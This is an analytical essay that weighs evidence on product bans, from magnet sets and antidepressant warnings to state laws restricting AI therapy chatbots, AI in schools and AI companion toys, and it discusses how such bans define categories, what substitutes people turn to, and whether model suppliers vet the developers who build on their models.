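High-powered magnet sets went on sale in the United States around 2009 as desk toys. A typical set contains 216 shiny balls, each 5 mm across, and costs less than $20. If a child swallows two of them, they can clamp together through the walls of the intestine and cut off the blood supply. Between 2017 and 2019, 25 children's hospitals treated 596 patients for injuries or risks from such magnets. About 46% needed a procedure such as endoscopy or surgery, and 9.6% had complications such as a perforated gut, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022). (Judge Moritz (2025), in *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, misread the second figure as deaths.)

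In 2012 the CPSC persuaded ten of the thirteen largest American sellers to stop selling the sets. In 2014 it issued a rule, in force from April 2015, that limited the strength of any magnet in a set if the magnet was small enough to swallow. The usual balls were at least six times too strong, so the rule effectively banned ordinary sets, although weaker ones stayed legal. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in November 2016, and the sets came back. The CPSC made them illegal again in 2022 with a broader rule that also covers magnetic jewellery, and the same court upheld that rule in 2025.

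Three sets of figures cover magnet injuries in children over the period of these changes. The CPSC estimated emergency visits. HealthDay (2020) reported figures from the same hospital database, adjusted for the number of children. *Magnet Injuries in Children* (Middelberg, Funk and colleagues, 2021) analysed records from poison centres.

| Measure | Sets on sale | Sets mostly off the market | Sets back on sale |
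|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits a year (Consumer Product Safety Commission) | 2,300 (2010–13) | 1,300 (2014–16) | 2,400 (2017–21) |
| Emergency visits per 100,000 children (HealthDay) | 3.58 (2009–12) | 2.83 (2013–16) | 5.16 (2017–19) |
| Poison-centre cases a year (Middelberg and colleagues) | 418 (2008–11) | 281 (2012–17) | 1,249 (2018–19) |

The last jump, from 281 to 1,249, is a 344% increase, since 1,249 is 4.44 times 281. Middelberg's team mistakenly calls it a 444% increase, and BMJ Group's *Thousands of young children worldwide still swallowing magnets despite increased regs* repeats that figure. Most poison-centre cases were mild, and only 3.9% of the children in the whole study had a confirmed medical effect.

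The injuries grew more serious as well as more common. *Magnet Ingestions in Children Presenting to Emergency Departments in the United States*, a 2020 study of the same hospital database, found that cases involving several magnets, which are the dangerous ones, made up a larger share after the sets returned to the market.

### How much credit the magnet rule deserves

Injuries from magnet sets began falling before the rule restricting them. Judge Ebel (2016), in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, pointed out that injuries reported directly to the CPSC dropped from 52 in 2012 to 13 in 2013 and 2 in 2014. Sales had already collapsed, from 2.7 million sets between 2009 and 2012 to fewer than 25,000 a year, because the CPSC had negotiated with sellers and taken legal action against those that refused. The court struck down the rule partly because the CPSC had justified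 it with injuries from before the collapse and hadn't explained why the improvement wouldn't last.

The improvement didn't last, though the end of the rule may not be the only reason. The companies that challenged the 2022 rule argued that the CPSC had also reduced its enforcement. Enforcement had become harder too, because most sellers had moved online. The CPSC's contractor found 69 sellers on internet platforms in late 2018. By 2020 only nine of them were still selling magnet sets there, and 29 new ones had appeared. An agency can negotiate with thirteen companies, but when sellers change this fast, a category-wide rule is much easier to apply than a series of separate cases.

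Doctors also rarely record what kind of magnet a child swallowed. The product was unidentified in about 75% of the emergency cases from 2010 to 2021, so some of those cases involved fridge magnets and other things the rule never covered. Ebel objected that 90% of the injury reports behind the first rule only "possibly" involved magnet sets. For the second rule, the CPSC based its main calculation on cases it could clearly link to the products.

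MagnetSafety.org's *2022 NEISS Data*, an analysis by one of the groups that sued over the 2022 rule, calculates that emergency visits for all swallowed or inhaled objects rose 67% between 2003 and 2022, which suggests that magnet cases might have risen anyway. It also applies the CPSC's early method for spotting magnet-set injuries to 2006 through 2008 and finds about 2,200, although the sets weren't yet on sale. This is a good reason to distrust the method, but it also weakens the group's own claim that magnet sets' share of magnet injuries didn't fall while the first rule was in force, because that claim relies on the same method.

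A general upward trend can't easily explain why magnet cases fell by almost half and then nearly doubled. Moritz added that magnet cases began rising in 2017, before the rise in cases involving other small objects that the companies blamed. Researchers could look for an effect twice, when the magnet sets left the market and when they returned, and injuries moved in the expected direction both times. Taking the sets off the market probably prevented roughly 1,000 emergency visits a year. About a fifth of all magnet cases led to a hospital stay or transfer, so roughly 200 of the prevented visits each year would have done so. The 2014 rule's separate contribution is much less certain.

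The 2022 rule is too recent to evaluate with these figures, since it applies only to magnets made after it took effect that October. Evidence from other countries is limited. BMJ Group describes a review of 96 studies in which bans were associated with fewer cases, but the reviewers found only ten national policies and often couldn't make direct comparisons.

The magnet rules blocked very little. The CPSC estimated that the 2022 rule would cost between $2 million and $35 million a year in lost enjoyment and profit, compared with at least $51.8 million in injuries. It also exempted magnets sold only to teachers, researchers and professionals, after the court criticized the first rule for ignoring the magnets' educational value. Adults can buy weaker magnets as desk toys.

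### The warning on antidepressants

A restriction can harm depressed teenagers more than it harms people who want desk toys. In October 2004 the FDA required all antidepressants to carry a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about an increased risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. It later extended the warning to young adults. The warning covered the whole class of drugs but was far milder than a ban, because doctors could still prescribe them. If the warning kept patients from treatment, a ban would probably keep more of them from it.

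The FDA had good evidence for its concern. *The addition of fluoxetine to cognitive behavioural therapy for youth depression (YoDA-C)* reports that the agency pooled placebo-controlled trials covering more than 4,400 young patients and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo, or one extra case for every 50 patients. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, note that most of the trials excluded actively suicidal patients and gave participants regular attention, so the absence of deaths may not carry over to ordinary care.

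The warning was meant to make doctors watch young patients more closely, but critics think it frightened doctors and parents away from treatment. In 2007 Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported that prescriptions of the most common antidepressants for young people had fallen by about 22% after the warnings, and that youth suicides in the United States rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004. A 2014 study of members of eleven American health plans, by Christine Lu and colleagues, compared adolescents in the second year after the warnings with the earlier trend. Antidepressant use was 31% lower and poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were about 22% higher, but suicide deaths didn't change.

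The largest case against the warning is a systematic review by Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*. They found 34 studies of what followed the warnings and kept the eleven whose designs met their criteria for reducing bias. Several showed significant reductions in mental health care, and the reviewers report marked increases in drug poisonings and suicide deaths afterwards. Only one study measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Soumerai concludes that the warnings may now do more harm than good, though the reviewers urge caution about the monitoring finding because so few researchers have studied it.

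### Whether the warning cost lives

Spielmans and colleagues reject most of the evidence that the warning caused suicides. They wrote before the 2024 review, but several of their objections apply to the kind of study it relies on.

Their simplest objection is that the boxed warning appeared in October 2004, so it can't have caused a rise in suicides that covered the whole of that year. Gibbons had expected a further large increase in 2005, but the rate barely changed. Defenders can reply that doctors may have reacted to the FDA's advisories, which began in 2003. This makes the timing possible, but it also lets a researcher choose between several starting dates, and the choice can affect the result.

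Drug poisonings are also a poor measure of suicide attempts, according to two researchers whose earlier work Lu's team had cited in support of the measure. Spielmans and colleagues also find it odd that prescribing fewer psychiatric drugs should lead to more poisonings with them. This is possible, since an untreated teenager may take someone else's pills. Spielmans and colleagues add that the share of young people on antidepressants changed by less than one percentage point in Lu's study. A large relative fall in a small number can still matter to the patients concerned, but it would be surprising if it changed the national figures much.

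All these studies are limited because the warning happened once, to the whole country. Researchers can compare what happened with a projection of the old trend, but anything else that changed in the same years can also affect the comparison. Spielmans and colleagues point out that in later years both antidepressant prescriptions and youth suicides rose, the opposite of what the critics' theory predicts. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* also rejects the claim that the warning led to more suicides. The FDA has never withdrawn the warning, so, unlike with magnets, researchers have no second change to compare with the first.

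Several studies using different measures found that care declined after the warning, so the decline is fairly well established. It is plausible that the decline killed people, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Such deaths wouldn't contradict the trials, because a drug can cause suicidal thoughts in one patient out of 50 while preventing the death of another who would otherwise have gone untreated. A regulator who looks only at the trials will see the suicidal thoughts but miss the prevented death.

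### Fifty years of argument about slow drug approval

Economists have made a similar complaint about drug approval itself since 1973, when Sam Peltzman published *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He studied the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs effective. Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and attributed essentially the whole drop to it.

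The drop in new drugs after the 1962 law would not have hurt patients if the missing drugs were ineffective. Peltzman argued that if doctors had been prescribing many ineffective drugs before the law, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors found out. He saw little sign that such declines were more common before the law than after it. He concluded that the law did patients about as much net harm as a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

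In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas checked this by comparing the United States with Britain, which had tightened its rules less. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but it also fell about threefold in Britain. The American law therefore probably explains only part of the decline. Simple counts also give the loss of a slightly altered antihistamine the same weight as the loss of a cure for leukaemia.

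Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, in return for deadlines on its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. Both findings could be right, since rushing a few decisions may cause mistakes even if faster review helps patients overall.

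This suggests that the right amount of caution depends on the patient, though it doesn't show that thalidomide should have gone on sale in 1961. One group of researchers has calculated how much the right amount varies between patients.

### A threshold for each disease

The FDA generally wants trials designed so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked what that limit should be to do patients the least harm. A higher limit lets through more useless drugs, with their side effects, but rejects fewer good ones.

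In a simplified version, suppose half of all new drugs work, and each goes through a trial that has a 90% chance of recognising a good drug at the usual threshold. Let C₁ be the loss from approving a useless drug and C₂ the loss from refusing a good one. The agency should approve a drug when its trial result, measured in standard errors, is above δ/2 + ln(C₁/C₂)/δ, where δ ≈ 3.24 is the average result for an effective drug.

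| Approving a useless drug is … as refusing a good one | Best threshold | Chance that a good drug passes |
|---|---|---|
| ten times as bad | 1.0% | 82% |
| three times as bad | 2.5% | 90% |
| just as bad | 5.3% | 95% |
| one-tenth as bad | 18% | 99% |

On these assumptions, the usual 2.5% threshold is right only if a false approval is about three times as bad as a false refusal. Isakov and colleagues estimated the harm from each kind of error using data on how much death and disability each disease causes, and also let the trial size vary. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was slightly too lax.

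A therapy chatbot for severe depression is harder to place on this scale than a drug for either cancer, because the seriousness of the illness makes it more harmful both to block a good chatbot and to approve a bad one. The patient may badly need help, which is a reason for a generous threshold. But many depressed people recover, so a chatbot that encourages suicide could kill someone who would have got well, whereas a patient dying of pancreatic cancer loses relatively little by trying a drug that fails.

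### What a ban on AI therapy would block

The strongest published result for a therapy chatbot comes from a 2025 trial of Dartmouth's Therabot. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among the depressed participants, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Those given the chatbot used it for about six hours on average.

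The trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times because a participant might be in danger, and 13 times to correct unsuitable Therabot responses, such as medical advice. So the trial is good evidence that a supervised chatbot is better than nothing for adults who are not in crisis.

Limbic compared its app with a self-help workbook, which offers patients more than a waiting list does. In the six-week trial, 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression received either Limbic Care or a PDF workbook with the same cognitive behavioural therapy exercises, without a human therapist. The app group spent almost four times as long on the material, 61 minutes in total against 16, but didn't improve more than the workbook group. Depression scores fell by 3.0 points with the app and 2.8 with the workbook.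 Anxiety scores fell by 2.7 points with the app and 3.5 with the workbook, but that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the groups' starting scores.

People who used the app's personalised sessions more saw their anxiety improve faster, but they had chosen to use those sessions, and only about 30% of the app group completed even one. When the researchers compared them with people who had made real use of the workbook, they had a clear advantage in daily functioning but not in anxiety or depression. The app appeared about as safe as the workbook, with 37% of its users and 38% of the workbook group reporting an adverse event. The trial excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, so it provides very little evidence about the danger that worries lawmakers most.

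Illinois bans the app when it works alone as therapy, but allows self-help workbooks. Limbic's trial suggests that patients would lose very little benefit under this law if everyone who lost the chatbot used a workbook instead. Therabot's trial suggests they would lose much more if they got nothing. Even the workbook's benefit is uncertain, because Limbic's trial had no untreated group, and people on the waiting list in Therabot's trial, who got no treatment, improved nearly as much as the workbook users. The two trials studied different people for different lengths of time, so this comparison is rough.

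A ban can also block chatbots that help human therapists. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (2025) followed 244 patients in group therapy with Britain's National Health Service. The 150 who used the Limbic Care chatbot between sessions attended more sessions, dropped out less and recovered more often than the 94 who used worksheets. But patients chose whether to use the app, and those who signed up in the first session may simply have been more determined to get better. Limbic employees also helped write the study. Illinois would probably forbid this use too, even though it has the most human supervision, because the state doesn't allow therapists to let AI talk to clients therapeutically.

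All the participants in these studies were adults, so the studies don't show whether therapy chatbots help teenagers. That makes a ban for teenagers easier to defend, but it also makes it impossible to estimate how much benefit they would lose.

### Better than nothing

Jacobson has said that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Many of them couldn't realistically see a good therapist instead of using a chatbot. Limbic's rating study, in which clinicians preferred AI sessions to human ones, is therefore less relevant to a ban than it seems, because a chatbot could be clearly worse than a therapist and still help someone who has none.

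A ban on therapy chatbots can reduce the total benefit to patients even if, as the usual objection goes, people may settle for a chatbot and put off finding real help. Suppose therapy gives a patient 10 points of benefit and a chatbot gives 3. If chatbots are banned and 10 out of 100 patients find a therapist, the total benefit is 100 points. If chatbots are legal and all 100 patients use one, the total is 300 points. This assumes the worst case, in which the 10 who would have found a therapist never see one. Even then, the ban does better only if more than 30 of the 100 would have found a therapist.

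That calculation favours allowing chatbots where care is scarce, but it averages gains and losses across different patients. The patients who give up real treatment may be the most seriously ill, for whom a six-month delay is dangerous, while most of the gains go to people with milder problems. The result would also change if a chatbot made some patients worse. If it made people who would otherwise have had no treatment 2 points worse on average, even a severe shortage of therapists would not justify allowing it.

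There is little direct evidence on whether the app delays people from seeing a therapist. Limbic asked the people in its trial how likely they were to arrange to see one in the next three months. Those who had used the personalised sessions became somewhat more likely than the workbook group to say they would, but the difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The result doesn't suggest that the app put people off therapy, but people who say they will see a therapist may not do so, and the trial didn't include people at risk of self-harm. Unlike a ban, approval would let a regulator deal with part of the problem by requiring the app to refer patients whose scores don't improve after a few weeks.

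### What bans in schools and toy shops would block

Most of the evidence on how AI affects learning is weak. Education Week reported in November 2026 that Stanford researchers had reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 that could test cause and effect. In those 52, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

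In an experiment at a Turkish high school, the effect of AI on learning depended on the kind of chatbot pupils used. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand pupils different help with mathematics practice. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, and a third had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. In the exam that followed, which pupils took without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had only books and notes. Those who had used the tutor version scored about the same as the books-and-notes group.

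A ban on all generative AI in schools, like the one New York City adopted for its younger pupils, would have prevented the harm from the first chatbot. It would also have blocked the tutor, but judging by the exam results, the pupils would have lost nothing. A better tutor might teach something that lasts, and the Stanford review suggests that some do. For now, a school that bans everything is giving up a possible benefit more than a proven one. It can also exempt a particular tutor much more easily than a state can repeal a law.

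Restricting AI toys would block even fewer measured benefits, since Common Sense Media found no sign that they teach better than ordinary toys. The most encouraging research involves simpler devices. Ying Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue with a Conversational Agent Promotes Children's Story Comprehension via Enhancing Engagement*, tested a smart speaker that read stories to children aged three to six and asked them questions as it read. The 117 children in the study understood a story better when their reading partner asked questions, and the speaker's questions helped about as much as a person's.

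That speaker asked prepared questions about one story. It didn't remember the child's secrets or tell her it was her friend, so a toy built the same way might well fall outside both states' bans. Children can get the educational benefit without a companion toy if it comes from good questions about a story. But if some of the benefit comes from a child's affection for the toy asking them, as parents whose child will only read with a favourite stuffed animal might suspect, the bans block something useful that researchers have yet to measure.

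## Where the category ends and what people use instead

The story-reading speaker is probably legal in California, but a plush owl that asked the same questions and remembered the child might not be. A ban's wording determines which useful products it blocks, which dangerous ones it misses, and what people can switch to, since anything outside the definition stays on sale.

### Four places to draw the line

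California defines its toy ban by product, Illinois defines its therapy ban by use, and New York defines its feature law by what a chatbot says and remembers. The GUARD Act, the federal bill on AI companions, is based largely on user group, since it would bar everyone under 18 from using these chatbots but still allow adults to. The table shows how each rule applies to four awkward cases.

| Case | By product (California) | By use (Illinois) | By feature (New York) | By group (GUARD Act) |
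|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary smart speaker in a nursery | Legal, because it isn't made for play | Legal | Legal if it never claims feelings or friendship | Legal unless its maker designed it as a companion |
| A reading tutor with an owl persona | Legal as an app, doubtful as a plush owl | Legal | Legal if the owl doesn't pose as a living character | Illegal if the design encourages simulated friendship |
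| A speech aid that lets an autistic child practise conversation | Legal as a teaching aid, doubtful as a toy | Doubtful if the maker promises better behaviour | Illegal if it acts as a friend | Probably illegal |
| A 16-year-old using a general chatbot as a therapist | Outside the law | Outside the law if the company doesn't offer therapy | Legal, but the chatbot may not act as a friend | Depends on what "designed to" means |

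Of the four, the 16-year-old's case is closest to the deaths that started the debate. Adam Raine was the same age and was using ChatGPT. A toy ban doesn't cover him because a phone isn't a toy, so California has to rely on its separate chatbot laws. New York's law covers his conversations, but somebody has to read them to find out whether the company broke the law. The GUARD Act would bar him from using a general chatbot only if its maker had designed it to encourage emotional interaction or something similar, which the maker would deny.

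Any rule that depends on age is hard to apply to the smart speaker. It probably runs on a parent's account, so an age check would register the user as an adult even when a three-year-old is talking to it.

If I were a legislator with one autistic constituent in mind, the speech aid is the case I would least like to leave to the definition of a banned category.

Senator Gounardes counts autistic children among those most at risk from AI companions, but they may also gain the most from a partner that can practise the same greeting as often as they need. A practice partner has to imitate a relationship to some extent, which the feature and group rules forbid. An aid that only turns a child's choice of pictures into spoken sentences is easier to defend because it doesn't converse with her. An approval system could weigh the evidence for each aid, but California's toy ban has no exemption for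 disability.

### The wording in California and Illinois

Under SB 867, an object counts as a toy if a company designed, made or marketed it for under-16s to play with. Marketing alone is enough, so a company that advertises its bear for play can't escape the ban by calling it a wellness device. But the ban doesn't cover a cute desk robot that a company designs for adults and sells to them, even if many of the robots end up in children's bedrooms.

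California exempts stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotion, but this exemption may add very little. If a companion chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship, the definition already excludes a voice assistant that can't. The exemption matters more if a court treats sustaining a relationship as just one example of how a chatbot can meet a user's social needs.

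The exemption for video games covers only characters that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and cannot keep up a conversation unrelated to the game. A maker can tell a general-purpose model to talk only about the game, but a determined child may still get it to talk about something else. A character with scripted lines would be much more likely to qualify.

The law also forbids any toy that "includes" a companion chatbot, and it's unclear whether that covers a plush bear with a pocket for a phone. A shop could sell the bear without electronics, and a parent could download the chatbot separately.

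Illinois uses purpose to define what it forbids. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* describes therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. Almost anything that makes people feel better might count as improving their mental health. Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) advises even companies that employ human health coaches to check that they aren't accidentally offering therapy.

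The act also exempts public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", so a company may be able to move a product out of the category by changing its advertisements. The act leaves open whether a chatbot can count as self-help material.

The act defines "therapeutic communication" even more broadly, to include reassuring someone in distress. But it applies that definition only in clinical or professional settings, and only to restrict licensed professionals. A psychologist in Chicago may not let a chatbot comfort a client between sessions, but the client can still turn to a general chatbot. The act's list of licensed professionals also leaves out physicians, so it's unclear whether the limits apply to psychiatrists.

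Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, reports that Ash, which then advertised itself as the first AI designed for therapy, blocked users in Illinois within days of the law. ChatGPT remained available there, although many people use it for therapy. Rinehart also doubts that regulators can say whether the law covers meditation apps and mood journals.

This outcome is hard to justify as protection for patients. It makes more sense as protection for therapists, and Rinehart notes that the governor gave protecting their jobs as one of the law's aims. Utah instead set rules for mental health chatbots on disclosure, advertising and privacy, so a company can say openly what its product is for and still operate there.

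### Protecting situations instead of groups

Categories of people are also hard to apply when one person fits several. Xu and colleagues describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. The rules for old people, sick people and isolated people may all apply, and they may conflict. If the software follows the strictest rule, the people with the most problems get the least help, while following whichever rule it matches first makes the result arbitrary.

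The researchers propose protecting people in vulnerable situations, whatever group they belong to. A situation combines the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, how the relationship is developing, and the product's design, such as whether it remembers past sessions. They describe five kinds of vulnerable situation: physical danger, emotional strain, distorted beliefs, loss of control over one's own decisions, and growing attachment to the chatbot.

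In an emergency, a chatbot should stop soothing the user and say how to get help, because comfort can delay a call for an ambulance. With someone who believes the neighbours are spying on him, it should acknowledge his fear without adding to his suspicions. With someone who is becoming attached to it, it should avoid endearments and encourage contact with other people. In all three cases, it should infer no more about the user than it needs to, let the user disagree with its assessment, and drop that assessment when the situation ends.

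Xu and colleagues would still let group membership raise the level of protection, but they reject "gating", in which membership alone triggers a restriction. Their position is hard to maintain for children, because they concede that age may be the only warning of the main risk. A rule against that risk therefore has to restrict children on the basis of age alone.

Attachment presents a similar difficulty. The researchers say it is visible only across many conversations, so a chatbot that discards its assessments may not detect that a user has mentioned fewer friends each month. New York's twelve-hour limit on memory has the same problem.

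Xu and colleagues admit that their requirements exceed what current systems reliably deliver. Their proposal also gives legislators little help in writing a better ban, because customs inspectors can recognise a banned product, such as a toy, but not a banned situation. It is closer to a design rule, and someone would have to test whether each chatbot followed it.

### The ban on electric shock devices

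American regulators have tried to ban one use of a product while leaving its other uses legal. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts treats people with severe mental disabilities, some of whom have broken their own bones or blinded themselves. It gives some patients electric shocks through the skin when they hurt themselves or attack others. Other practitioners use shock devices to help people give up smoking or alcohol.

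The FDA's *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020) banned the devices for those two behaviours only. The agency was worried about burns, panic and post-traumatic stress, and found only weak evidence of lasting benefit. It didn't extend the ban to devices for quitting smoking because a smoker usually controls the device, can switch it off, and can tell a doctor about any harm. In a vulnerable setting such as the Massachusetts centre, the same machine is much more dangerous because somebody else usually controls it or it fires automatically, and the patient may be unable to connect the shocks with the harm or describe it to anyone.

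The centre sued, as did parents and guardians of patients who wanted the treatment to continue. In the D.C. Circuit's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), two of the three judges struck down the ban. Federal law bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner prescribes a "legally marketed device" for any condition. The devices were still legal for smokers, so the majority held that the FDA couldn't stop practitioners using them on other patients. The judges agreed that the FDA could have banned the devices altogether.

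Chief Judge Srinivasan, who dissented, saw no reason why Congress would force the FDA to choose between allowing a very risky use and banning a valuable one. He pointed out that the agency already regulates other devices by use. It puts one type of electrical brain stimulator in class II for insomnia and in class III, the strictest class, for depression.

Congress sided with the FDA in 2022 by giving it express power to ban a device for some of its uses. The FDA's *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024) would restore the ban. Unlike the state toy bans, it would also cover devices already in use, though researchers could still apply to study them. The agency first expected to finalize the ban in May 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026). Filter's *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda* reports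 that the agency then moved the date to November and that the devices were still in use in Massachusetts. The FDA had first proposed the ban ten years earlier.

The case suggests that a ban on one use of AI would need clear legal authority. States may have an advantage because the court stressed that they, not the federal government, have traditionally regulated medical practice. Illinois relied on much the same power when it restricted AI therapy.

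Enforcement would be harder for chatbots, though. Only one centre in the country uses the shock devices to treat self-injury, so an inspector knows where to go. If a chatbot were legal for homework but illegal for therapy, people could use it for either on the same phone, and only what they typed would distinguish the two uses.

### Flame retardants and close substitutes

A narrow definition also gives companies a reason to sell a slightly different product. Chemists call the worst version of this "regrettable substitution," in which a company replaces a harmful chemical with a similar one that turns out to be harmful too.

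Flame retardants are the standard example. In 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned Tris, which contains bromine, from children's sleepwear because it might cause cancer. Some manufacturers switched to a version with chlorine. Researchers soon found that it also damaged genes, and manufacturers stopped using it in pyjamas, but it later became common in sofa foam. Another brominated flame retardant for foam went out of production in the United States in 2004, and one of its main replacements also contained bromine.

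In 2015 a group of consumer, health and firefighters' organisations asked the Commission to stop dealing with these chemicals one at a time and ban a whole class, the organohalogens, from children's products, furniture, mattresses and electronics casings. Organohalogens are carbon-based chemicals that contain bromine, chlorine or a related element. The Commission agreed in 2017 to begin work on a rule, and asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, how to assess so many chemicals.

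The National Academies answered in 2019 that the chemicals differed too much to treat as one class. They proposed 14 subclasses based on chemical structure, physical properties and likely effects on the body. If the Commission had good data on some members of a subclass, it could use that data to judge untested members instead of testing every chemical.

Lawmakers could divide talking toys in a similar way. One subclass might contain toys that remember a child and act as her friend. A second might contain toys that use the same kind of language model but forget everything when switched off, and a third would contain toys that ask prepared questions about a story. Evidence that one toy in the first subclass harmed children's friendships would then count against the others in that subclass, but much less against toys in the third. Both state bans already do some of this by covering only companions,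 but they don't distinguish among companions.

The comparison with chemicals is weaker when a product can change after sale. A chemical stays in its subclass, but a maker can add memory to a toy bear with a software update, so a rule for subclasses of toys would have to cover updates too. Substitution can also be good if a maker avoids the ban by removing the features that worried lawmakers.

### Where the users go

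Users, like makers, find substitutes. Xu and colleagues argue that users who lose an emotionally responsive chatbot don't gain human support but move to models they can download and run themselves, or to role-play communities, where the risk may be greater and harder to see. This is plausible, but the paper has no new data on how many people move or what happens to them.

General chatbots were already a common substitute for therapy when Illinois acted. Ryan McBain and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. More than nine in ten users said the advice helped, though that doesn't mean they got better.

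These figures make it likely, but don't show, that some of Ash's users in Illinois moved to ChatGPT. The law may have left those people worse off. In Limbic's rating study, clinicians preferred sessions from a language model with a therapy layer to sessions from the same model without one. That study didn't test Ash, and a badly built therapy app could be more dangerous than a general chatbot. Researchers could learn more by comparing how people in Illinois and in states without such a law used chatbots before and after August 2025.

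Australia provides some early evidence from a much larger ban. Since December 2025, ten big social media platforms have had to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The government said the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January. Downloads of smaller apps such as Lemon8 and Yope jumped around the time the ban began, but the country's online safety commissioner said use of such apps had not jumped.

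That is encouraging for supporters of bans, but it covers only the first weeks, and we can't tell from a closed account what its owner did next. Some children may have opened new accounts with a false age. Displacement could also be much greater for companion chatbots than for social media. A teenager who moves alone to a small social media app finds none of her friends there, but she can switch chatbots by herself and lose only her history with the old one.

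Adults can adapt quickly when a product is blocked. After Italy's privacy regulator intervened in 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around online blocks rose. A four-year-old can't do this, so what replaces a banned toy depends mostly on the parents. A parent who wanted the toy to keep the child busy may hand over a phone instead.

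The FDA has to consider substitutes before it bans a device. It compares the device's risks and benefits with those of the treatments doctors currently use instead. For people who injure themselves, it found that other treatments usually work without shocks, even in some of the most difficult cases. Its estimate of the cost of banning shock devices, from nothing to about $9.2 million a year, depends mainly on whether patients would have to move to another facility.

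State lawmakers have no such duty, but the same comparison would help them. They would have to ask what children play with instead of a talking bear, and count general chatbots as well as human therapists among the alternatives to AI therapy.

### Model suppliers as gatekeepers

Toy makers are numerous and easy to replace, but many of them rent their models from a few large companies. Those suppliers could stop a harmful toy by refusing to serve its maker, which would not require a new definition of a toy.

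PIRG's March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, examined how well AI suppliers vet the developers who use their models. According to da Costa, PIRG's researchers built simulated teddy bear chatbots on three major platforms in less than 15 minutes each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* explains that suppliers' age limits apply to the people who use a chatbot, but often not to the developers who build products on the model. A company could therefore be allowed to put a model in a toy for a 4-year-old even though a 12-year-old is not allowed to open an account. When PIRG signed up as a developer with Google, OpenAI and xAI, it encountered "no substantive vetting".

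The report is better evidence about vetting than about how many toys contain these models. The researchers counted toys whose advertisements named a leading model, and a seller may name ChatGPT just to attract buyers, even if the toy doesn't use it.

*Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* (Landymore) reports PIRG's conclusion that the AI companies do little to police their developers. Politicians have put more pressure on toy makers than on AI companies. In *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026), two senators ask the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies market unsuitable toys deceptively. The senators cite OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13.

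OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear, shows that suppliers can act fast when they want to. But OpenAI acted only after PIRG published what the bear said, so its own checks either missed the problem or didn't lead it to act. Kumma could also run on the Mistral model that gave worse answers about matches in PIRG's tests. A supplier that cuts off a toy maker may send it to a less careful competitor.

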